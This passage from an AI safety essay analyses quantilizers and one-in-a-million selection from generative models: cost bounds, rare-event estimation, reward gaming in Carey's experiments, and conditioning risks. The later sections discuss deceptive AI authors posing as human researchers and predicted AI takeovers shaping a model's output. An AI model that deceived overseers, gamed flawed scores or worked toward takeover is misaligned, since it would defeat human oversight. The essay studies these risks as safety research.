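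Those few bits had a large effect, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a selection accomplishes. When Wang and colleagues supplied the "Okay" opening to an Olmo model that had not been trained with RL, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. The opening has a probability of 0.14, so forcing it takes only 2.8 bits. It works because "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of the model's training data, so two tokens are enough to steer the model towards that kind of document.

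*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. RL left more than 83% of token distributions almost unchanged with one training method, and more than 98% with another. Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices recovered the accuracy gains. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed one bit per token, so adding it up across tokens doesn't give a KL total.

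KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) put the base model first, the reverse of the order that gives the 20 bits. They found that this divergence, measured on a new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost, and that RL usually moved a model less than supervised fine-tuning did. Their values aren't comparable with the 20 bits either, because conditioning on the top millionth gives an infinite divergence when the base model comes first.

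Training already moves models by hundreds of bits, but that doesn't mean a further 20 bits must be harmless. Much of what training changes is style and format, while all 20 bits select for judged quality. A developer who selects from a trained model is also no longer starting from a distribution over human writing. If the case for safety rests on what people would write, the developer has to count the training too, or argue separately that the trained model is a safe starting point.

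### When the cost of each step is separate

Multiplying the density ratios of successive steps gives a bound that holds even when harm depends on the whole history of a project. That bound is too pessimistic if the total harm is a sum of separate harms, one for each step, and the choice at one step doesn't affect the harm from any other. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q at every step multiplies the expected harm from each step by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q as well. For ten top-millionth choices, the bound is then a million instead of 10⁶⁰.

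Taylor's original work covered independent repeated decisions of this kind. Quantilal control, a later generalization, allows one decision to affect the next. It describes the task as a finite Markov decision process, in which the system moves between states and the chances of reaching the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. A reference policy, such as the way a person would act, takes the place of the base distribution. The designer doesn't know what each state costs, but assumes that costs add up over time and that the reference policy's average cost is at most 1. The quantilal policy maximizes

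average reward − η × (largest ratio of visit frequencies).

The ratio compares how often this policy and the reference policy visit each state, and η is the weight the designer gives to the unknown cost. At η = 0.001, visiting some state ten times as often as a person would adds a penalty of 0.01, and visiting it a million times as often adds a penalty of 1,000. The designer sets η instead of fixing q in advance, and the policy selects hard only where the reward outweighs the penalty.

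An algorithm can find the policy in polynomial time, but it needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody could write down for a research project.

The assumption about costs is also strong. Suppose ten changes to a program are each harmless alone but together open a security hole, and an ordinary programmer makes each one independently with a probability of one in ten. All ten then occur in one project in ten billion. If a flawed grader ranks each of these changes, and nothing else, in the top tenth at its step, selecting from the top tenth every time makes the hole certain. This selection makes each change only ten times likelier but makes the harm ten billion times likelier.

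Quantilal control penalizes this only if its states record the earlier changes. "All ten changes made" is then a separate state, and the policy incurs a penalty for visiting it ten billion times as often as a person would. If the states record everything that has happened, this is the same as bounding the density ratio of the whole project. Otherwise, the designer has to decide which combinations of steps could be harmful, and the states are most likely to omit the combinations nobody thought of.

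### Twenty bits as a message from an optimizer

One critic of quantilizers argued that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is effectively a perfect optimizer whose strategy has to fit into n bits, because the two perform equally well to within a constant number of bits. On this view, one-in-a-million selection is equivalent to a perfect optimizer limited to a 20-bit strategy. The critic added that MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea. The critic therefore concluded that quantilizers are a failure too.

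To match a quantilizer, the optimizer can use a pseudorandom generator to produce a numbered list of samples from the base distribution. A list of several million will almost certainly include a sample from the top millionth, and the optimizer can identify that sample by its number in a little over 20 bits. This works for any base distribution that a computer can sample from.

Matching the optimizer with a quantilizer is harder. The optimizer's best n-bit strategy must appear about once in 2ⁿ samples from the base distribution. If it does, everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ is at least as good, so the quantilizer performs at least as well. For the strategy to appear that often, the base distribution must favour short descriptions, as with random computer programs in which each additional bit halves the probability.

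With such a base distribution, 20 bits of selection do amount to a 20-bit optimized message, but that is only about four letters of random text, too short to specify a research paper. One commenter made the same point about a coffee-making robot. Almost all random motor commands make the robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random actions needs an extremely small q to do anything useful, and with a q that small it is close to a maximizer.

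The same commenter then changed the base distribution. Suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed in making coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of human attempts will do better than the people. Such a quantilizer is technically equivalent to an imitator of humans that receives two bits from a superintelligence and uses them as its random seed. Another commenter made the more general point that quantilizers are safe or smart only relative to a base distribution.

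That seems right, and it greatly weakens the critic's conclusion. With a human base distribution, the 20-bit message is something like "draft number 734,206". The optimizer can only pick one of a million drafts that a person might have written. Best-of-a-million sampling works exactly this way. If one of the drafts is harmful and the grader scores it highest, 20 bits are enough to select it, so the argument doesn't show that selection is safe either. With a top-millionth choice at each of ten steps, the optimizer sends ten such numbers, each chosen in light of the work so far, and can steer the project to a result that no person would have reached.

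The commenter also noted that two systems with the same outputs may work differently inside. A superintelligence that computes the best 20 bits might affect the world in ways that counting output bits doesn't cover, for example by disturbing the memory of the computer it runs on. Drawing a million samples and ranking them with a simple program avoids the problem, because no part of the procedure is a superintelligence.

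### Doing better than the people in the data without a grader

A model can also surpass the people it learned from without anyone scoring its outputs. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results, but no ratings or rules. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player's in their data.

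They did so only at a low temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model's most probable choices even more probable. At the normal setting, a model that imitates its data perfectly plays like the average of the players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this average can't beat the best player. Near zero temperature, the model plays the most probable move almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote. If weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, the vote removes the mistakes.

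The gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players' moves were too similar, and they found less variety in that dataset.

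In bits, this is far from mild. Suppose that half of all players find the best move in any position and that the rest scatter over different mistakes. One ordinary player in 275 billion would then play the best move 38 times in a row, while a model that always follows the majority would do so in every game. Over 38 moves, which is about the length of the games that Zhang and colleagues analysed, that is 38 bits. (Their model was much weaker than this. At the lowest temperature, it agreed with a strong chess engine's first choice only 30% of the time.)

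Yet those 38 bits don't carry the usual risk, because a majority vote favours common moves instead of high-scoring ones. It makes a strange move that one player in a million would choose less likely, and there is no proxy score to exploit. The bits limit how much harm selection could do in the worst case, and a majority vote is far from that case. Its weakness is that it turns a mistake most players make into a mistake in every game.

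In research, majority voting could remove slips in algebra or code, where people tend to go wrong in different ways. But like a penalty on unfamiliar drafts, it would probably discard any breakthroughs. Zhang and colleagues likewise claim only "denoising of errors" and no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. A developer could still use majority voting for routine steps and reserve the 20 bits of selection for choosing the idea.

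## Testing mildness with the quantilizer's cost bound

Twenty bits of selection can make a harmful draft a million times more likely, but a harm that was rare enough to begin with will still be rare after selection. We can test for this using Taylor's bound on the hidden cost of quantilizing. The test requires only the accepted fraction q and the average harm of ordinary drafts, so it works even if nobody knows which drafts are harmful.

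### The bound and its proof

Let B(x) be the probability of a draft x under the base distribution, and Q(x) its probability under a quantilizer. Let c(x) be the draft's hidden cost, the harm that the proxy score leaves out. This cost can be arbitrarily large but never negative.

A quantilizer discards most drafts and multiplies the probability of the others by at most 1/q, so for every draft

Q(x) ≤ B(x)/q.

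Multiplying both sides by c(x) preserves the inequality, because c(x) is never negative. Adding up over all drafts then gives

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(x)·c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution.

Let c(x) be 1 if the draft x would cause a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a catastrophe. If the base distribution produces a catastrophic draft with probability p, the quantilizer produces one with probability at most p/q.

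The proof makes no assumption about the grader, so it holds even for one that scores harmful drafts higher. No smaller multiplier would work for every such grader. If one draft in 10 million is harmful and the grader ranks all the harmful ones first, they make up 10% of the top millionth, which is exactly p/q.

Best-of-n obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no draft more than n times as likely. For catastrophes the limit is lower, because best-of-n can only pick a catastrophic draft if at least one of the n draws is catastrophic. If the base rate of catastrophe is p, this has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million draws and a base rate of one in a million, that is 63%, while the quantilizer's bound is 100%.

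### Why quantilizing is the best strategy under this limit

Taylor also proved, as MIRI's announcement mentions, that no strategy with the same limit on cost gets a higher average score. Suppose all the developer knows about the cost is its average under the base distribution.

The proof starts with a strategy that makes some draft more than 1/q times likelier. The developer doesn't know which drafts are harmful, so that draft may be the only harmful one. If it is, all the expected cost comes from it, and the strategy exceeds the limit. So a strategy that is guaranteed to stay within the limit must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

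The second step finds the best strategy under that cap. The developer raises the probability of the highest-scoring draft to the cap, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. Every other draft gets zero, and the resulting strategy is a quantilizer.

Some strategies that sound cautious fail this test badly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers systems that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. With a continuous range of actions, any single action has a base probability of zero, so these systems have no guarantee. The guarantee is nearly as weak for text. If a page involves about 3,000 bits of free choice, a typical page has a base probability of around 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and a system that always returned that page would make it 2³⁰⁰⁰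 times likelier.

A developer who knows more about the harm can do better than a quantilizer. Suppose, as before, that one draft in 10 million is harmful and that the harmful drafts all score at the top. The developer can remove them by discarding the top ten-millionth of drafts and choosing from the rest of the top millionth. This also discards any good drafts that score as high, and it works only if the developer has reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

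Another suggestion is to weaken the guarantee. Taylor's bound covers every conceivable cost, including one that is high only for a single arbitrary text. The weaker guarantee would cover only the costs that an efficient program could learn to recognize, and a second system would be trained alongside the quantilizer to look for them. This could permit stronger selection, but the guarantee would no longer cover harms too subtle for the second system to learn.

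### What one in a million requires

Let t be the largest chance of catastrophe that a developer will accept for each selected output. The bound guarantees this if p/q is at most t, so the base rate must satisfy

p ≤ t × q.

For a tolerated risk of 1%, this gives:

| Accepted fraction q | Bits | Multiplier | Highest acceptable base rate | Harmless drafts needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
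| 0.01 | 6.64 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 19.93 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

(The last column assumes 95% confidence and independent draws, none of them harmful. All the figures follow from the formulas and are not published estimates.)

If the developer accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe per request, a base distribution that produces a catastrophe once in 1,000 drafts is safe enough for selecting from the top tenth. For one-in-a-million selection, the catastrophe rate must be below one in 100 million drafts. If the developer plans 1,000 such requests and wants the total risk to stay below 1%, the rate must be below one in 100 billion.

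The bound is uninformative once the base rate p reaches q, because p/q is then at least 1 and no probability can exceed 1. If one ordinary draft in 10,000 is harmful, the bound for the top millionth is 100. The selected draft may still be unlikely to be harmful, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The actual risk depends on how well harmful drafts score. Let s be the share of harmful drafts that score high enough to be accepted. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted draft is harmful is

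p × s / q.

Taylor's bound is the risk in the worst case, s = 1, where every harmful draft scores in the top fraction q. If harm is unrelated to the score, then s = q and selection leaves the risk at one in 10,000. If harmful drafts tend to score badly, the selected draft is safer than an ordinary one.

This suggests a second way to pass the test, since s may be easier to measure than p. A developer could have people or other models write harmful drafts and grade them. If none of 3,000 such drafts scores high enough for the top millionth, s is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the base rate only has to be below one in 100,000. But drafts written for a test may score differently from the harmful drafts that the model would produce by itself.

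### Counting harmless drafts

*Quantilization*, an online reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Language models have made one fairly easy to build, at least approximately, but the base rate needed to interpret the bound is still very hard to obtain.

Showing by counting that the base rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million drafts, all of them harmless. A person reading one draft per minute would need about 2,500 years of full-time work to check them.

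Testing only the selected drafts is cheaper. The developer can run the whole million-draw selection 300 times and have people read just the 300 winners. If all of them are harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a harmful winner is below 1%, without assuming the worst case. The 300 million draws would cost $300,000 at a tenth of a cent per draft, which is affordable for an important project. At $300 per draft, the spending limit for each attempt in the recent tests on open mathematical conjectures, they would cost $90 billion. The result applies only to the grader, prompt and kind of task in the test.

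Both methods assume that a reader can recognize a harmful draft. If so, the developer could skip the statistics and just read the winning draft before using it. The bound is therefore most valuable for harm that a careful reader would miss, and counting harmful drafts can't establish a base rate for such harm.

Evidence about such harm would have to come from what happened after people used similar work. Even if people had acted on 100 million research papers and none had led to a catastrophe, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophe is below about one in 33 million. That bound is three times too high for one-in-a-million selection. The evidence would also come from human papers, which a model's drafts may not all resemble.

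### Estimating a rate without observing the event

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without first finding an input that causes one. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If a different internal feature of the network produces each of these extremes, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the 20 probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰.

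Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the features are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in 100. An estimate that might be off by 38 orders of magnitude is little use to a developer who needs to know whether the rate is above or below one in 100 million, so most of the work is finding out which features occur together.

The Alignment Research Center describes a similar failure in a method that models a network one layer at a time. In its example, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer recomputes the function and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. But a model that doesn't capture the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

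A natural way to fit such a model is to minimize its KL divergence from the network's real behaviour. But KL divergence is an average, so the fitted model can leave out a feature that matters only in extremely rare cases. The Center's example is a feature for lethality, which would be nearly useless for describing ordinary inputs but very informative about catastrophes.

#### How the methods have performed

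Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had to estimate these rates using only 65,536 model calls.

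The best methods used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the event is more common and corrects for the change. For example, suppose a modified model makes each harmful draft a million times likelier, and 5% of its drafts are harmful. Each harmful draft then counts as one millionth of a draft, so the estimated base rate is 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. The developer needs only a few hundred draws, because the correction uses density ratios that the developer can calculate from the two models.

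Wu and Hilton also tried a method that, unlike importance sampling, doesn't need to find examples of the event. It records the model's internal activations on 65,536 inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way to make about 4.3 billion artificial records. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, which would almost always have given an estimate of zero at this budget.

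More recent results are less favourable to importance sampling for the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events.

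Parulekar and Liu propose a staged method that starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so eight stages that each keep a tenth give one in 100 million. The method had less overall bias than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates.

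For the cost bound, underestimating the base rate is much worse than overestimating it. An overestimate makes the developer select less than they safely could, but an underestimate by a factor of 100 turns a supposed 1% limit on risk into no limit. When Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a heavy penalty for underestimates, recombination scored better than their own method, and they suggest that a method that errs toward overestimates may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk.

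All these experiments concern a single token from a very small model, and the randomness comes from the inputs. A developer selecting research instead has a fixed prompt and random outputs, each thousands of tokens long. Of the work Parulekar and Liu describe, the closest to this case is by Angell and colleagues, who steer a model towards unsafe answers to a fixed prompt and then apply importance sampling. This needs far fewer samples than counting unsafe answers does. But if the steered model never produces the kind of harm that matters, the estimate will be too low, and the developer won't be able to tell from the result.

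Somebody also has to define the event. The Alignment Research Center suggests having a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action for signs of catastrophe, with plenty of time and permission to run experiments. For one-in-a-million selection, the model's false alarms would have to be rarer than one in 100 million, or they would obscure the rate the developer is trying to measure.

The Center doesn't expect accurate estimates in general, because the problem is computationally intractable. It hopes for estimates good enough to detect a model that would sometimes cause a catastrophe deliberately, since such a model should cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident. Such estimates would be valuable, but applying the cost bound requires a rate that is right to within a small factor.

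### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor's proof requires a cost that is never negative. Carey asks what happens if the part of an action's value that the score leaves out can be positive as well. Suppose that this hidden value never exceeds some maximum benefit, b, and that its average under the base distribution is at least −k. Carey extends Taylor's bound to show that the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

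(k + (1 − q) × b) / q.

With b = 0, this is Taylor's bound. With a positive b, the guarantee can be poor even if ordinary drafts do no net harm. Suppose every draft outside the top millionth does one unit of unseen good, and every draft inside it does 999,999 units of unseen harm. The average net harm under the base distribution is exactly zero, but a one-in-a-million selection always returns a draft that does 999,999 units of harm.

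A developer can avoid this by counting harms without letting benefits offset them. Taylor's bound then applies again, but the average cost may be much higher. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Research may be like this if many papers eventually do great good or harm and nobody can tell in advance which. People who publish such papers get the benefits as well as the harms. A quantilizer can keep the harms while losing the benefits, unless its score reflects them.

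Carey also shows that quantilizing is not always the best choice. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. A huge loss on the first and a matching gain on the second would leave the base average unchanged while making the strategy's result arbitrarily bad.

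The bound holds as long as the average hidden cost is finite, even if a single draft's cost has no upper limit. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thought that the guarantee disappears without such a limit, and Jermyn agreed that this was a good point. The objection does matter in practice, because rare, enormous costs make the average hard to measure. If one draft in a billion does a billion units of harm, it adds one unit to the average, and a test of 300 million drafts would miss it about 74% of the time.

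#### Experiments with flawed scores

Carey tried quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right when it should have driven to a finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was the ordinary score of a pinball game, in which a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In each task, Carey compared a system trained to maximize the score with one that imitated recordings of human players, and with quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring recordings.

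The maximizers got high scores but performed badly by the designer's real standard, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

The pinball game was the only task that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and quantilization didn't do best there, possibly because these quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recordings and so only approximated the distribution in the theorem. A developer who samples from a fixed model and ranks the results avoids that problem. The strictest setting was only 6.6 bits, so the experiments provide little evidence about 20 bits.

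### Whether the extra selection is worth its cost

Jermyn thinks a quantilizer's power and danger increase together, and compares the gain of log(1/q) bits with the computation required, which grows as 1/q. The limit on harm also grows as 1/q, so going from the top tenth to the top millionth gives six times as many bits but raises the limit by a factor of 100,000.

He gives two reasons why safety declines. Selecting less likely outputs weakens the formal guarantee, and more capable people can do more damage even when their behaviour is typical. The 1/q multiplier covers only the first reason. If a developer prompts for an extremely capable biologist, the base distribution changes, and a base rate measured with the old prompt no longer applies.

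Carey's results fit well with the reply that quantilizers were meant as a safer alternative to maximizers, not as an improvement on imitation. The theory fits too, since a maximizer has no finite multiplier and imitation has a multiplier of one. But a developer who asks for one-in-a-million work has already decided that imitation isn't enough, so Jermyn's trade-off is the relevant one for them.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested a gradual route in which the model keeps training on its own outputs while its concept of good biology research slowly improves. Jermyn didn't find this very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a dangerous model. Going slowly doesn't improve the cost bound either. If each round of training keeps the best tenth of the previous round's outputs, six rounds give the same top millionth.

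Jermyn's comparison is weaker in how it measures the gain, because bits measure rarity, not quality. If quality follows the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the average quality of accepted drafts grows as 1/√q, so reducing q a hundredfold raises it tenfold.

#### Letting the bound choose q

One proposal is to derive q from theory, so that designers are less tempted to adjust it by hand. Its proponent expected the damage from the proxy's errors to stay roughly constant as the proxy improved and selection became stronger.

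Taylor's bound provides one way of doing this. If the score is right apart from the hidden cost, and the hidden cost of ordinary drafts averages k, then the quantilizer's true expected value is at least

average score of the accepted drafts − k/q.

The best q maximizes this guarantee. The guarantee is the total score of the accepted drafts minus a fixed amount k, all divided by q. Like an average, it rises when one more draft is accepted only if that draft scores above the current guarantee. At the best q, the guarantee therefore equals the score of the lowest-scoring draft accepted.

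For normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations from the mean, this gives the following values (calculated from the formula, not published):

| Best q | Average hidden cost of ordinary drafts, k | Largest expected cost after selection, k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.0034 | 0.34 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.00028 | 0.28 | 3.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.19 | 4.75 |

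The third column supports the proponent's expectation, since the possible damage changes little while q falls by a factor of 100,000. But one in a million is the right setting only if ordinary drafts have an extremely low hidden cost. If a catastrophe is as bad as losing 1,000 standard deviations of quality, that means about one catastrophe in 5 billion drafts.

If the value of drafts follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, hard selection is justified at much higher hidden costs. One in a million is then the best setting if an ordinary draft's average hidden cost is about 1/2,000 of its average value. This is the strongest argument for selecting so hard, and it depends on breakthroughs being as concentrated as that distribution implies.

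If q is too large, the quantilizer accepts too many mediocre drafts, and if q is too small, nearly every draft it accepts may have a high hidden cost. There is often a good range in between. But if the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful, no value of q works, and the developer needs a different score.

One alternative design accepts every option whose score is within a set percentage of the best. This avoids mediocre results but loses the cost bound. If only one draft in a billion comes within 10% of the best score, each accepted draft becomes a billion times more likely. A more promising remedy is to make sure the task has a safe, easy solution. A system told to make a paperclip would get steel and simple tools, so many ordinary plans would score well. For research, this means choosing questions that competent people sometimes answer, which also allows a larger q.

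### A budget in bits

The requirement p ≤ t × q can be rearranged to give the amount of selection that a developer can afford:

affordable bits = log₂(t/p).

With a tolerated risk of 1% and a base rate of one in a million, the budget is 13.3 bits, enough to select the top one in 10,000. A base rate of one in 100 million allows 19.93 bits, enough to select the top one in a million. Each tenfold reduction in the base rate adds 3.32 bits, and each tenfold reduction in the tolerated risk removes the same amount.

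Whether a given number of bits of selection is mild therefore depends on how often ordinary drafts cause harm. If one in 10 billion does, one-in-a-million selection passes the 1% test, because the chance of a harmful result is at most 0.01%. If one in 200 does, even selecting from the top tenth fails the test, because the chance could be as high as 5%.

The formula also shows how much selection a given amount of testing can justify. A million drafts without a single harmful one show that the base rate is below about three in a million, which allows 11.7 bits of selection at a tolerated risk of 1%. To justify the remaining 8.2 bits of one-in-a-million selection, the developer needs either 300 times as many clean drafts or evidence that harmful drafts rarely reach the top of the ranking.

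## What else lies in the one-in-a-million tail of a generative model

The base rate in the bound on expected harm is how often the model's own drafts are harmful. People's track record is evidence about that rate only if the drafts resemble what people write. But a model also learns from fraud, fiction and the output of other AI systems. Even if such texts are rare among research papers, they may not be rarer than papers by one-in-a-million researchers.

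### Who wrote the extraordinary text?

Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as a kind of backward inference. Given a text, the model infers which states of the world most likely produced it, then predicts what else those states would produce. In one of their examples, a prompt says that Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead.

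An extraordinary research paper may be the work of a rare human, an AI system or somebody who invented the data, or it may come from a novel about a great discovery. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn adds the possibility of a deceptive AI that pretends to be an extremely capable and well-meaning biologist. He expects something non-human to turn up more often as the developer samples less likely authors, and he isn't sure how to avoid it.

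How much each explanation matters depends on how common such texts are and how often they clear the bar. Let r be the share of research texts with a non-human author, and a the share of those texts that clear a bar which only a fraction q of human texts clear. Among the texts above the bar, the odds are

non-human : human = r × a : (1 − r) × q.

Suppose that one text in 10,000 has a non-human author, and that a tenth of those clear the one-in-a-million bar. They make up one text in 100,000, so they outnumber the texts by one-in-a-million humans ten to one. In total, eleven texts in a million pass, or one in 91,000, so finding one takes 16.5 bits of selection instead of 19.93. A developer would find a passing draft about eleven times sooner than expected and might wrongly attribute this to a good prompt.

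The table varies the two shares, all of them invented.

| Texts with a non-human author | Share of those that clear the bar | Non-human texts per human text above the bar | Bits to clear the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 19.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 19.79 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 18.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 16.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,010 | 9.96 |

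Mild selection mostly avoids this problem. If one text in 10,000 is non-human, non-human texts can make up at most one in 1,000 of the top tenth.

A proof is no less correct if an AI system wrote it, so a non-human author doesn't make the paper worse. But it does undermine the argument that the paper is safe because people rarely write harmful ones. If one in 100 of the non-human texts above the bar does hidden harm, then in the ten-to-one example about 0.9% of the texts that pass are harmful, and no amount of data on human researchers would reveal this.

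Repeating an experiment exposes invented data, and a proof checker rejects a fictional proof, but neither check rules out an AI author whose work is correct. A developer could instead ask for a paper dated 2015, when no language model could have written one. But a text dated 2015 may have been written later, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even metadata such as a web address can be fake or wrong. If one in 100,000 texts with that date is really a recent AI text, and a tenth of those AI texts clear the one-in-a-million bar, then AI texts are as common above the bar as human ones.

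### How many bits can imitation supply?

In 2022, one alignment researcher argued that imitating people can safely provide only a limited number of bits. Suppose a developer prompts a model for a paper that a particular researcher will write in 2050. To be useful, the model has to predict decades of new ideas. But if it predicts too well, it may predict that an AI will have taken over by then, and return what that AI would write under the researcher's name. The AI might design that text to help bring about the takeover. Nobody knows how wide the gap is between too little generalization and too much, so requests for work from the near future are safer.

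One possible remedy is to alter the model's internals so that it predicts a world without a takeover. The difficulty of this can be measured in bits. If the model gives humanity a one in 32 chance of avoiding a takeover, 5 bits are enough. If the chance is one in a million, it takes 20 bits. In that case, most worlds without a takeover are ones where something else very unlikely happened, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and hardly any contain researchers who worked in peace until 2050.

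Those 20 bits measure the rarity of a future, not of a person as in "a one-in-a-million researcher". About twelve living people are one-in-a-million researchers, so a world that contains one is ordinary. This part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to a developer who wants the kind of work these people already produce, because it doesn't take a strange world to explain that work.

The argument does apply to work that nobody alive could plausibly write, such as a complete solution to a problem that has defeated all twelve, or a one-in-a-million draft by a one-in-a-million author. Such a text has no ordinary explanation, so the model has to fall back on the least improbable strange one. The argument also uses the number of bits to measure how far the model must generalize beyond its data, and generalizing that far is a problem for rare people as well as rare futures.

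The researcher still considered this the best of the simple approaches to alignment. If human-level AI were a month away and nobody could delay it, the researcher would advise asking the model for alignment research from the near future and reading each result before asking for more. A commenter suggested having the model predict the same short period repeatedly, with the predicted researcher starting each time from written notes on all the previous work. This avoids predicting the distant future, and the developer can occasionally ask the real researcher whether the predictions are still accurate.

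### Unlikely weather and suspicious coins

One reader objected that an unlikely condition doesn't always require much optimization. If rain and sunshine are equally likely each day, any particular sequence over 20 days has a probability of about one in a million. A world with that sequence is still ordinary, because some sequence had to occur. In the reader's more useful example, the developer specifies weather that changes voter turnout in key districts. The voters then elect politicians who regulate AI strictly, so a malicious AI becomes less likely in the predicted world.

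The reader worried that the model might find the weather suspicious and infer that a powerful AI was controlling it. Another reader compared this to finding ten coins on a table, all showing heads. By chance, this happens one time in 1,024, but someone may have arranged them. If one person in 100 would arrange the coins, and would always choose heads, then deliberate arrangement is about ten times more likely than luck. Any particular mixed sequence is just as rare by chance, but it isn't suspicious because hardly anyone would arrange the coins that way.

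An improbable text is evidence of an optimizer only if an optimizer would be more likely than chance to produce it. Requiring a certain language or subject therefore provides little evidence of an optimizer, but requiring extraordinary research provides more, since a capable optimizer would produce such research if asked. The objection is right about the bits that specify a task, but it does little to ease concern about 20 bits of quality.

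### Errors too small to show up in training

A model could be badly wrong about one-in-a-million events even with no AI-written text in its training data. Training a model to predict text amounts to reducing KL(data ‖ model), an average that large errors about rare texts hardly affect.

Suppose a model gives a total probability of one in 10,000 to some kind of text that people never write. This adds only 0.0001 nats per text to the divergence, while a few pages of text contain thousands of bits of free choice. But if the grader scores these texts above all others, a developer who selects the top millionth of the model's output would get only texts of this kind, because they are a hundred times as common as needed to fill it.

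The opposite error adds even less to the divergence. If brilliant papers make up one in a million of the data but the model produces them once in a billion drafts, the increase is about 0.000007 nats, yet the developer would need a thousand times as many draws to find one. In either case, the model's one-in-a-million tail can differ completely from the human one, even though the model predicts ordinary text almost perfectly.

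The model also has little data from which to learn the tail. If twelve living researchers are one in a million and each writes 200 papers, they produce 2,400 papers, spread across many fields and not labeled as the best. The model has to extrapolate from these and from more ordinary work. A larger model may extrapolate better, but its average accuracy is not good evidence that it does.

### Staying close to an imitator is not staying close to people

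*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers limit a system's KL divergence from a learned imitator of people, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. It starts by observing that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so small divergences between the system and the imitator, and between the imitator and people, don't guarantee a small divergence between the system and people.

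For example, suppose a person never deletes a certain file, but an imitator deletes it one time in 1,000. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes deletes the file.

#### The theorem

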